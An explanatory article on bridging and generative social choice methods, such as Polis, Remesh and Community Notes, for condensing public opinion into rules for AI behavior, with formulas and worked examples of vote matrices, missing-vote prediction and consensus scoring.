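# Bridging and generative social choice for turning open-ended public opinion into rules for AI behavior

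## The task of turning open-ended answers into rules for AI

Bridging and generative social choice are two families of methods for condensing a large group's written answers to a question into a few short texts. In bridging, participants vote on one another's answers, and an algorithm looks for those supported by people who usually disagree. Generative social choice adds a language model, which drafts new texts and predicts how much each participant would agree with them. Bridging spread through public consultation and peacebuilding, while generative social choice comes from the mathematics of voting. Since 2023, researchers have used both to ask the public how AI systems should behave.

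Developers already write rules for their AI systems. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft published a code of conduct in September, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's equivalent, the Model Spec, as a mix of background values and explicit rules. Anthropic took comments on its constitution from more than a dozen outside reviewers. OpenAI has tried to consult more widely. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec, and made changes where the two disagreed.

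Open-ended answers are hard to turn into rules because a majority can agree with answers that contradict each other. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) asked 273 members of the US public how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. One person wanted it to rely on health agencies such as the CDC and the WHO. Another wanted it to give well-known facts from both sides of the debate. A third wanted it to avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. The team estimated that 55% of participants agreed with each of these answers. If a developer made a rule of every answer with majority support, the rules would require the assistant both to discuss vaccines and to avoid discussing them.

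### Why a ballot or an average fits badly

A ballot with set options avoids the mess of open-ended answers, but whoever writes the options settles much of the outcome. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union but nothing in between, however popular it might have been. A referendum in Uruguay was worse, because it covered a single bill with more than 500 articles. A team there ran an online consultation alongside the vote, in which 16,499 people commented and voted on separate points. They were divided on public safety but agreed across camps on several other topics, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Featured Case Studies*.

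Set options also limit people to the pollster's wording. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Taiwanese consultation about Uber in which Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. A pollster who had used only the ruder statement would have recorded a split and missed the agreement.

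Questions about AI behavior are often open-ended. For example, OpenAI has asked the public under what conditions, if any, assistants should give medical advice, and answering "yes" would not specify those conditions.

Open-ended answers also can't be averaged directly. If one person wants a speed limit of 30 and another wants 50, the mean is 40, which is also a speed limit. "Answer directly" and "refer the person to a doctor" have no such midpoint. Someone could draft a compromise, such as "answer simple questions and refer the rest", but many others are possible, and neither person has endorsed this one. Software can convert texts into lists of numbers and average those, but the result is another list of numbers, and whoever or whatever turns it back into a sentence still has to choose the compromise.

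### Statements, votes and the vote matrix

The solution is to aggregate people's reactions to the texts rather than the texts themselves. Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, describes the common pattern, in which everyone may respond to a prompt, everyone evaluates some of the responses, and the system distils the evaluations into a result. Ovadya calls this "generative voting" because the participants supply both the votes and the options.

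Each short text is called a statement. The votes form a table called the vote matrix, with one row per participant and one column per statement. Small and colleagues write the entry for participant *i* and statement *j* as *v*<sub>ij</sub> and set it to +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for a pass. The entry stays blank if the participant never saw the statement. The number of taxi drivers who accept a statement is the number of +1 entries in its column, counted over the taxi drivers' rows.

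In practice, most of the vote matrix is blank because nobody reads every statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in the Taiwanese consultation submitted 197 statements and each voted on an average of 10.57, about 5% of the total. Some methods therefore predict the missing votes from the votes people cast and from the text, a step researchers call elicitation inference.

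Voting on each other's statements shows which views participants share. In one of its studies, OpenAI let people write in criteria for a good response but showed those criteria to nobody else, so the only rating each one got was from its author. Researchers can get ideas from such answers but can't tell which ones other people share.

Even with a full matrix, reaching one decision requires an aggregation function, a rule that takes in everybody's judgments and returns one outcome. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, where they propose a similar table for the preferences of all humanity, but they take no firm position on which function is right. Much of the difference among the methods lies in which function they use.

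### An invented example

In this invented example, 100 people say how an AI assistant should handle medical questions. They fall into groups A (60 people), B (30) and C (10). Everyone votes on all five statements, so the vote matrix has no blanks.

| Statement | A approves (60 people) | B approves (30 people) | C approves (10 people) | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: "answer directly and cite sources" | 100% | 10% | 0% | 63 |
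| R: "decline and refer to a doctor" | 0% | 90% | 0% | 27 |
| S: "always say it is not a doctor" | 60% | 70% | 50% | 62 |
| T: "answer in line with the user's faith" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| U: "say how sure it is" | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85 |

The totals weight each group by its size. For U, that means 54 people from A, 27 from B and 4 from C.

Approval doesn't measure how much people care, so suppose each person also rates every statement from 0 to 6. P's supporters in A give P a 6, R's supporters in B give R a 6, and T's supporters in C give T a 6. People give a 3 to every other statement they approve of and a 1 to every statement they don't.

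These two sets of numbers already disagree about the winner. U leads on approvals, 85 to 63. On average rating P leads comfortably:

- P: (60 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 37 × 1) / 100 = 4.06
- U: (85 × 3 + 15 × 1) / 100 = 2.70

Most people can live with U, and nobody is enthusiastic about it.

### Where the three approaches came from

The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* describes an open-source website where people post statements of under 140 characters and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis' *Motivation* dates the idea to around the time of Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring. Polis' makers wanted a comment system that would stay coherent with millions of users and preserve minority opinions, and they left out replies and threads so that newcomers could join at any point. They first developed it in 2012. Polis came into national use in Taiwan after the Sunflower Movement,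 the mass protests of 2014, when the government asked g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, for a way to listen to the public at scale. This led to vTaiwan, a process that used Polis in 2015 for a consultation on Uber with close to 2,000 participants. Polis clusters people who vote alike into opinion groups and gives a statement a high bridging score when all the groups tend to agree with it.

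Remesh, a commercial platform, started in the same year. Its founder, Andrew Konya, was a physics PhD student with friends on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. During the fighting of November 2012, one of them jokingly challenged him to build software that could represent the will of the people, according to Remesh (2021). The company later turned to market research to fund itself. Peacebuilding use resumed in 2020, and the United Nations has since run more than 60 sessions on the platform, according to *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). In these sessions, called collective dialogues, a moderator sends out an open question, and hundreds of people answer at once and vote on each other's answers. Within minutes, the moderator sees how each demographic group voted and can ask a follow-up. The groups (by age, sex, religion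 and so on) are fixed in advance, and the bridging score Konya's teams use is an answer's lowest agreement rate in any group.

Generative social choice is a newer, academic approach that builds on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Halpern and colleagues noticed that picking a few statements from a vote matrix is the same problem as electing a committee by approval ballot, with statements as the candidates. Social choice theory already had fairness tests for committees, such as justified representation, which requires that no large enough group with a shared preference goes entirely unrepresented. Fish and colleagues then treated every possible statement as a candidate, not just those that participants had written. People can't vote on an unlimited list, so a language model answers two kinds of query. It predicts how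 highly a given participant would rate a given statement (a discriminative query), and it writes the statement that a given set of participants would rate highest by a stated measure (a generative query). Fish and colleagues proved what the method guarantees if the model answers perfectly, then tested how well a real model answers.

OpenAI funded the work that brought Remesh and generative social choice to AI policy. In May 2023, its nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) named Polis among its inspirations, asked each team to involve at least 500 participants, and encouraged applicants to choose questions without yes-or-no answers. Nearly 1,000 applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) lists the ten winners, including Konya's Collective Dialogues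 team, which used Remesh, and a Generative Social Choice team. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, and wrote that developing better processes mattered more than the specific answers. It later set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

### One statement, a slate or a policy

"What the public wants" can refer to three quite different products, and it is easy to produce one and present it as another.

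One goal is a single statement that everyone accepts. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) note in *Generative Social Choice* that most earlier work with language models had this goal. The common-ground lists from Polis and Remesh are similar, since each statement has to win acceptance across groups on its own. In the invented example, the candidates are S and U, which draw real support from all three groups. But A and B disagree about whether the assistant should answer medical questions at all, and neither "always say it is not a doctor" nor "say how sure it is" settles that. A report that listed only S and U would be accurate about both but would give the impression that these 100 people have no serious dispute.

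A slate is a small set of statements that represents the public's views, including its disagreements. It can include both P and R, although they contradict each other, because each represents different people. Choosing statements by popularity alone does not produce such a slate. Halpern and colleagues describe a public in which 51% agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, so a list of the most-approved statements contains only the first set. In the invented example, a slate of ten in strict proportion to group size would give A six places, B three and C one. C's place might well go to T, "answer in line with the user's faith". T would describe C fairly, but its place on the slate would not be a reason to build an assistant that follows it.

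A policy consists of policy clauses, each a rule that the developer could apply. It has to specify what the system should do, so it cannot contain both P and R unless another clause states when each one holds. A policy also needs things that votes don't supply. Konya, Schirch and colleagues treat representativeness and quality as separate goals, and bring in experts to improve quality by removing ambiguities and dealing with edge cases. Ovadya cautions that a single round of responding and voting elicits gut opinions, and that important decisions call for slower formats such as citizens' assemblies, where participants have time, access to experts and careful moderation.

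Common ground may not be enough to complete a policy. Konya, Schirch and colleagues borrow the idea of finding common ground from peace negotiations, and they observe that final peace agreements often include trades between the sides as well as points of consensus. In the invented example, a drafter could write S and U into the policy with little resistance. The assistant would still need a rule for whether to answer the question, and people disagree about that, with 63 approving of one course and 27 of the other.

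## Collecting statements and estimating missing votes

Polis and Remesh both produce a vote matrix. Most people on Polis only vote, though they can also write statements, while everyone on Remesh writes an answer and then votes on other people's. Most of the matrix is blank on both platforms, so the results depend partly on how each platform treats missing votes.

### A Polis conversation

An organizer starts with a short prompt. Small and colleagues advise against narrow questions, such as whether to change a meeting's time, and leading ones, such as "Should we ban all guns?" A question as general as "What problems are you facing?" can work if the participants know the context. The organizer usually adds a few seed statements so the first participants have something to vote on.

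Participants vote on one statement at a time and can cast a handful of votes or hundreds. Anyone who thinks a view is missing can write a new statement, but few do. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote statements.

Moderators can approve each new statement before participants see it, or let statements through and remove bad ones later. In the Uber consultation, they removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered, which left 98 of nearly 200. Polis' makers now recommend lighter moderation. Deciding whether a statement is "already covered" takes judgment, and Small and colleagues admit that the platform relies on benevolent moderators.

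Polis also records the author of each statement as agreeing with it, without asking. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) checked this assumption against authors' earlier votes. It measured how other people's votes on each of those earlier statements correlated with their votes on the author's new one, then combined the correlations to predict the author's own vote. Of 14,105 statements by participants, 6,980 had enough data for a usable prediction. For 18.5% of those, it predicted that the author disagreed. Some of these predictions must be wrong, so the share of false votes may be different. But people can have reasons to post a view they don't hold, such as wanting to see how others react.

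### Which statement comes next

Polis picks the next statement at random, but with unequal odds. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists what raises a statement's chances: it helps to predict where people fall in the range of opinion, it is likely to foster consensus, or it is new. Frequent passes lower them. Small and colleagues give the weight for a statement as:

Priority = [*P*<sub>agree</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>pass</sub>) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2<sup>3 − N/5</sup>)]<sup>2</sup>

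*N* is the number of votes on the statement so far. *P*<sub>agree</sub> is (1 + number of agrees) / (2 + *N*), so it starts at one half, and *P*<sub>pass</sub> works the same way. *E* is how far from the center of Polis' opinion map someone would land by agreeing with this statement and voting on nothing else. It tends to be high for statements that split the participants. The last factor favors new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 2 after 15 votes and is close to 1 after 50. The chance that a participant sees a statement next is its weight divided by the total weight of the statements still available to that participant.

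Suppose that U ("say how sure it is") and T ("answer in line with the user's faith") from the invented example each have 20 votes, none of them passes, with 17 agrees for U and 2 for T. Suppose also that there is a new statement with no votes, and that *E* is zero for all three. The new statement then has a weight of 5.06, U has 1.37 and T has 0.04. If these were the only statements left, the next participant would have a 78% chance of seeing the new one, a 21% chance of seeing U and a less than 1% chance of seeing T.

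U's weight is 36 times T's because the formula squares the sixfold difference in agreement. A high *E* could make up for this, but T's (1 + *E*) would have to be six times U's for the weights to be equal. So a statement that only a small group likes is shown to participants early on but may rarely be shown after that.

The penalty for passes is meant to filter out confusing statements. According to the Computational Democracy Project, people are actively discussing whether participants also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language. That would be a problem for a consultation on medical AI, where a doctor's carefully worded statement could be penalized for its technical terms.

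Timing matters too. People who arrive early never see later statements unless they come back, and early statements have longer to collect votes.

### A Remesh dialogue

A Remesh moderator works from a discussion guide, a planned sequence of messages, polls and open prompts. Participants first give demographic details, which define the groups compared later. In the AI policy sessions that Konya and colleagues ran, participants then got a briefing on AI assistants and the issue being discussed, such as medical advice. They responded to prompts about their experiences and the tradeoffs involved before the moderator asked what the policy should be.

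For each open prompt, participants write an answer before they can see anyone else's, which Remesh's *How AI Can Reduce Participant Bias* presents as a guard against conformity. In a live session, the platform submits whatever they have written once 80% of the allotted time has passed. They then vote on a small sample of other people's answers, 8 to 10 chosen at random according to Remesh's *Hidden Insights*. In one exercise, they agree or disagree with a single answer. In another, they choose between two answers, which helps separate the answers they prefer from those they merely accept.

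In a live session this takes a few minutes. Each participant then sees what share of the group agrees with their answer, along with a representative selection of other answers. Remesh shows moderators the figures for each demographic group and "Highlights", which are up to ten answers chosen so that each participant is likely to strongly agree with at least one.

Sessions can also run asynchronously. Each person goes through the guide alone and votes on answers from people who came earlier, but doesn't see the group's results after each prompt. This is easier to organize but loses most of the back-and-forth. For their dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues held a live session, then reopened it for a few days to people who had missed it. They say a typical dialogue has around ten open prompts and takes 15 to 60 minutes.

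| | Polis | Remesh |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Optional, at any point | Everyone, before seeing other answers |
| Voting | Agree, disagree or pass, as often as the participant likes | Agree or disagree on a small sample, plus choices between pairs |
| Choice of what to show | Favors new, popular and divisive statements | Random |
| Results shown to participants | Optional map of opinion groups and leading statements | In live sessions, support for their own answer and a selection of others |
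| Following up | Anyone can add a statement | The moderator can send a new question |

Because voting on Polis is open-ended, participants who vote more have more weight in the raw totals. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) points out that some opinion groups vote more than others, so a simple count of agree votes can favor the more active groups. Remesh's fixed exercises spread the voting more evenly.

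### Why most of the matrix is blank

Each run of the AI policy process involved about 1,500 people, 5,000 text responses and nearly 100,000 votes. A table with a row for each person and a column for each response would have about 7.5 million cells, and the votes would fill about 1.3% of them.

That comparison is a little unfair because the 1,500 people were spread over three dialogues and answered different prompts. A single prompt is a better test, such as the vaccine question, which had 273 participants. If each wrote one answer and voted on nine others, the votes would fill 3.3% of the matrix. This share falls as sessions grow, because each extra participant adds a row and a column but only nine votes. With 1,000 participants, it would be 0.9%.

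With nine votes per answer, the margin of error on a simple percentage would be around 33 points either way. Estimates for subgroups would be even less reliable. Of the 273 participants, 82 were under 34, so a typical answer would have about three votes from young people, too few for a bridging score that compares age groups. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this sparsity the key technical challenge for platforms of this kind.

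### How Polis handles missing votes

Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills the remaining blanks with each statement's average. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as -1, a statement with eight agreeing and two disagreeing averages 0.6, so everyone who never saw it gets 0.6. The next step subtracts that average from every vote on the statement, so the filled-in votes become zeros and don't shift anyone's position.

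People who voted on few statements have rows made up mostly of zeros, so they bunch together in the middle of the opinion map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by √(*C*/*C*<sub>p</sub>), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*<sub>p</sub> is how many that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements is moved twice as far from the center. Small and colleagues call the method "somewhat ad hoc". The correction can overshoot because routing tends to show people divisive statements first, and their votes on those already place them far from the center.

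Polis uses the filled-in votes only to draw the map and form opinion groups from it. It calculates a group's agreement rate on a statement from the votes people cast. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) still objects on democratic grounds to assigning people attitudes they never expressed. The objection has some merit, because a person's filled-in votes can help determine which group their real votes count toward.

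A more pessimistic option is to count missing votes as disapprovals. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) did this with 18 Polis datasets. It reports that 56.3% of the responses were approvals, 27.3% were disapprovals and 16.4% were neutral. Extrapolating from so many approvals would have made it trivially easy to find a set of statements that included something each participant approved of. The votes also weren't a random sample, because routing had influenced which statements each participant saw.

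### How Remesh predicts votes

Remesh predicts each participant's missing votes. Remesh's *Percent Agree* describes a score for each participant on each answer, above zero if the person agreed and below zero if they disagreed. Choices between pairs of answers raise or lower these scores. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, estimates the missing scores. The published "percent agree" is the share of participants whose score is above zero. On a prompt like the vaccine one, well over 90% of the reported agreement would come from predictions.

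A latent factor model, a common form of collaborative filtering, assigns a few numbers to every participant and every answer. It adjusts them until multiplying each participant's numbers by each answer's roughly reproduces the known votes. One of these numbers might happen to track caution about medical advice. A participant who agreed with "refer to a doctor" would then score high on that number, and the model would predict that they also agree with other cautious answers.

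A model that uses only votes can't predict how people will vote on an answer that has no votes yet. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu et al., 2022) introduces STUMP, which combines a latent factor model with a language model so that it can also use the text of each answer. STUMP can treat "ask your physician" as similar to "refer to a doctor" before anyone has voted on it, and what it learns in one session or language can carry over to another.

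Konya and colleagues measure data efficiency as *NK*/*n*, where *N* is the number of people, *K* is the number of statements, and *n* is the number of votes or other responses collected. Suppose everyone writes one statement and casts ten votes. With 100 people, there are 10,000 person-statement pairs and 1,000 votes, a ratio of 10. With 1,000 people, there are a million pairs and 10,000 votes, a ratio of 100. They report that STUMP can keep the number of votes per person constant as the group grows, so the ratio rises without limit. A higher ratio is useful only if the predictions are good.

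*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives STUMP's reported accuracy as 75 to 80%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people agree overall. In the Polis figures above, 67% of the non-neutral votes were approvals, so always predicting "agree" would be right about two-thirds of the time. If Remesh participants are similar, STUMP's advantage over that rule is modest, at about 8 to 13 percentage points.

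Errors can also distort the totals. If a model is right about 80% of the people who agree with an answer and 80% of those who don't, an answer with 10% real support would show up at 26%. Out of 100 people, the model would correctly count 8 of the 10 supporters but also mistake 18 of the other 90 for supporters. An answer with 30% support would show up at 38%. The cutoff at zero can instead push totals toward the extremes. If everyone's predicted score is just barely positive, the answer gets 100%.

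Remesh advertises "a high level of confidence" on its product page but gives no error rate there. Konya and colleagues were more cautious in their 2025 peacebuilding work, where they worried about rejecting a good statement because it was predicted, "perhaps incorrectly", to have low agreement in one subgroup. They added a second way of selecting statements to reduce that risk.

### Eleven answers at 55%

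The contradictory vaccine answers come from a Remesh screenshot in a paper by Konya and colleagues. It shows eleven answers, all with 55% agreement. Several are near-duplicates, but they also include the CDC and WHO answer, the one telling the AI to "steer clear of the topic all together", and one that would limit the AI to information from the American Medical Association.

The identical figures are the easiest part to explain. The screenshot looks like part of a list sorted by overall agreement, so neighboring answers would have similar scores. If the scores of 273 answers followed a bell curve around 55% with a standard deviation of ten points, about eleven would round to 55%. Sorting doesn't explain why an instruction for the AI to avoid the subject has majority support.

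People may simply be tolerant. They voted on each answer separately, so they could agree with both an answer and its opposite. Two answers can both reach 55% if as few as 10% of participants agree with both. Later in the same process, 1,000 people voted directly on the finished vaccine guidelines. Of these, 94% supported a clause that the AI should always suggest a medical professional, and 64% supported one that it should offer a range of evidence where consensus is missing, so at least 58% must have supported both. But those two rules are compatible, whereas "steer clear" isn't compatible with either version of answering.

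The predictions could also be producing the pattern. When an answer has few votes, a model may rely on how often each participant agrees with answers in general. If 55% of participants tend to agree, the estimated agreement for every such answer will drift toward 55%.

In the subgroup columns, religious participants score higher than non-religious ones on eight of the eleven answers and tie on two. Their scores are higher both for relying on the CDC and the WHO (61% to 49%) and for an answer saying that people shouldn't take the vaccine until there are proper human studies (57% to 53%). This could be because the model relies on general agreeableness, or because religious participants really are more agreeable.

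The paper doesn't settle this, because the screenshot shows only the final percentages, not the number of votes behind them. Even the raw votes might not help much in comparing two particular answers. If each person voted on nine random answers, there is only about a one in four chance that any participant voted on both "steer clear" and the CDC answer. A better check would be to hide some of the votes on this prompt and see how well the model predicts them. The pair choices would also help, since they make people pick one answer over another. Without such a check, 55% for "steer clear" is weak evidence that most participants wanted an AI that refuses to discuss vaccines.

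### Language models as predictors of Polis votes

Polis was built without any language processing, but in 2023 its makers, Small and colleagues, tested whether a language model could predict its missing votes. They worked mainly with a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents discussed how to improve the area. They gave the model a participant's previous votes and asked it to predict whether that person would agree or disagree with another statement. The model had no special training for the task.

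Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model predicts well, since one that gave everyone the average agreement rate would also be calibrated. But this model was at least 90% confident in most cases. If it was right 90% of the time in those cases and 50% of the time in the rest, it would be right at least 70% of the time overall.

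Good average calibration can hide bad predictions for unusual people. Suppose the model is 90% confident in every prediction but right only half the time for 5% of the participants. If it is right about 92% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 90%. Small and colleagues warn about such participants, whose views don't fit a standard ideological package. Someone who trusts doctors completely but also wants medical answers in line with their faith might be one.

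They suggest publishing real and predicted tallies side by side, or publishing predicted tallies only where confidence is high. They reject using predictions to replace participants with simulations, for ethical and performance reasons.

Later systems go further and predict reactions to texts that nobody has voted on. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, a language model writes candidate group statements. A second model, trained on how participants ranked statements on another issue, predicts how each person would rank the candidates. These predictions are used only to shortlist four candidates, which the participants then rank themselves to decide the winner.

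## Scoring statements by agreement across groups

To calculate a bridging score, someone has to decide who the opposing groups are and how to combine their votes, and these choices can change which statement scores highest. Polis multiplies the agreement rates of the groups it finds in the votes, while Konya's teams take the lowest rate among their preset groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, places people on a scale instead of sorting them into groups.

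### How Polis finds its groups

Once Polis has filled in the blanks, each participant has a row of numbers, one per statement. Polis reduces each row to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which first finds the direction along which the votes vary most. A direction is a list of weights, one per statement, and a participant's position along it is the weighted sum of their votes after subtracting each statement's average vote. PCA then finds a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining variation. The two positions are the participant's coordinates on the opinion map.

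In Taiwan's Uber consultation, filtering left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. Small and colleagues report that the first direction, which separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, captured 22% of the variation. The second captured 6.2% and mostly reflected attitudes to regulation. The map left out the other 72% or so. Much of that may be noise, but the map can't show a real disagreement along a third direction.

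This can happen even in the invented example, with its 100 people and five statements. If people's votes are otherwise random within each group, the first direction mainly contrasts P ("answer directly") with R ("decline and refer to a doctor"), and the second mostly reflects votes on S ("always say it is not a doctor"). T ("answer in line with the user's faith"), the statement that sets C apart, has little weight in either direction. On the map, C's average position is closer to B's than to A's, although B and C have little in common.

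Polis next groups nearby participants with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm places *K* centers on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average position of its participants. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To save computing time, Polis first sorts participants into 100 small clusters and then groups those clusters.

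Polis tries dividing participants into *K* groups for every *K* from 2 to 5 and keeps the *K* with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the groups are. For each participant, the coefficient is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the rest of their own group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. A participant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 scores 0.75. The best *K* can change repeatedly as votes arrive, so Polis changes the number of groups only after a new *K* has scored best four times in a row.

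Because *K* starts at 2, Polis reports at least two groups even if the participants don't really split. It never reports more than five. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find these groups and that k-means is an old method that can detect only a limited range of patterns. However, the results of k-means are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

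### Multiplying the rates or taking the lowest

Polis estimates each group's agreement rate as (1 + number of agrees) / (2 + number of votes), counting only that group's votes. It uses the same formula for overall agreement in routing.

Group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus", is the product of these rates over all the groups. The added 1 and 2 are a smoothing term that prevents division by zero and stops a handful of votes from producing a rate of 0% or 100%. As a result, a group also counts as 50% in favor of a statement that none of its members has seen. In the invented example, C's 40% approval of U ("say how sure it is") becomes 5/12, or 42%, so U would get a higher score if nobody in C had voted on it.

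Max-min agreement is simpler. If *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of group *j* that agrees with statement *i*, the score is:

*b*<sub>i</sub> = min(*a*<sub>i1</sub>, *a*<sub>i2</sub>, …, *a*<sub>iN</sub>)

Konya and colleagues used the score with demographic groups for their AI policies. They compare it to the philosopher John Rawls' idea of judging a society by its worst-off members, with groups in place of individuals. Others use the score to grade whole lists of statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) grades a list by the highest max-min agreement of any statement on it, to see whether at least one statement satisfies every political group.

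The table shows both scores for the invented example, without smoothing. The last two columns combine B and C into one group of 40.

| Statement | Product, three groups | Max-min, three groups | Product, C merged into B | Max-min, C merged into B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: "answer directly and cite sources" | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| R: "decline and refer to a doctor" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S: "always say it is not a doctor" | 0.21 | **0.5** | 0.39 | 0.6 |
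| T: "answer in line with the user's faith" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U: "say how sure it is" | **0.324** | 0.4 | **0.698** | **0.775** |

With three groups, S wins under max-min because half of C approves of it, while 40% approves of U, a difference of one person. U wins under the product because its much stronger support in A and B outweighs that difference. After the merger, with all votes unchanged, 31 of the 40 people in the combined group approve of U and 26 approve of S, so U wins on both scores. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* warns that the Polis score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and the same is true of max-min agreement.

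Polis scores also depend on the number of groups, so they aren't comparable between conversations. A statement with 80% agreement in every group has a product of 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Max-min agreement would be 0.8 in both cases, but it is sensitive to sampling error. Suppose a statement has 70% support in each of 20 groups, and each estimate has an independent standard error of five points. On average, the lowest estimate will be around 61%. Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to set the score by chance.

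Neither score checks whether the winning statements are compatible. The eleven vaccine answers that tied at 55% overall are an example. In the seven demographic groups visible in Konya and colleagues' screenshot, agreement with the answer telling the AI to "steer clear" of the topic never falls below 51%. That answer ties for first on max-min agreement with three others, including one asking for well-known facts from both sides. Agreement with the answer recommending the CDC and the WHO falls as low as 49%. These gaps are too small to mean much, but requiring agreement across groups still leaves contradictory answers tied for first.

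### A general formula

Konya and colleagues criticize their own score because it ignores the size of the groups and the least agreeable one dominates it completely. They propose a weighted average of the groups' agreement rates:

*R*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>, with *w*<sub>ij</sub> = *e*<sup>α(*b*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>ij</sub>)</sup> *s*<sub>j</sub><sup>β</sup>

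Here *s*<sub>j</sub> is group *j*'s share of the population and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the max-min agreement. The exponent is zero for the least agreeable group and negative for every other group, so a larger α shifts weight toward the least agreeable group. β sets how much a group's size matters. When β is 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, and when β is 0, all groups count equally. When β is ½, a group's weight depends on the square root of its size, which Konya and colleagues call quadratic apportionment.

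| Special case | α | β | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 0 | 1 | **0.85** | 0.62 |
| Quadratically apportioned agreement | 0 | ½ | **0.80** | 0.61 |
| Soft max-min | 3 | 0 | 0.55 | **0.58** |
| Quadratically apportioned soft max-min | 3 | ½ | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| Max-min agreement | ∞ | 0 | 0.40 | **0.50** |

The "soft" versions can use any finite α above zero, and 3 is only an example. With α at 2 and β at 0, U would win by 0.61 to 0.59. The votes provide no basis for choosing 2 over 3. Konya and colleagues leave open which setting is right, and the answer may depend on the situation.

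The formula doesn't cover the Polis score, because it gives a weighted average, which can't be lower than the lowest rate. The Polis score is a product of the rates and usually is lower. For U, the product is 0.324, while the lowest rate is C's 0.4.

### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work out who usually disagrees, its software predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as:

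rating = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

The first term, μ, is an overall average. The rater intercept *i*<sub>u</sub> is higher for generous raters, and the note intercept *i*<sub>n</sub> is higher for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The factors *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale that runs roughly from left to right. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The software fits all these numbers together by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a regularization penalty on large values.

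A simple case shows why people read the note intercept as agreement across groups. Let μ be 0.5 and every rater intercept be 0, with rater factors of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Everyone on the right rates a partisan note 1 and everyone on the left rates it 0. A note factor of 0.5 and a note intercept of 0 predict both ratings exactly. Suppose both sides rate another note 1. A nonzero note factor would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other, so predicting both ratings exactly requires a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.5.

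The size of the camps doesn't affect the intercept as long as the penalty is negligible. If 90 of 100 raters are on the right, the partisan note has an average rating of 0.9, but its intercept is still 0. Once the model has accounted for viewpoint, careless raters have as much influence as everyone else. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose adding a term for each rater's quality in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*.

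The method can also score statements in a consultation, using votes instead of ratings. But X's version has only one scale, and people can disagree in more than one way. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. Adding a second scale reduced the error on held-out ratings by 6%, while a third barely helped. The paper interprets the first scale as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions.

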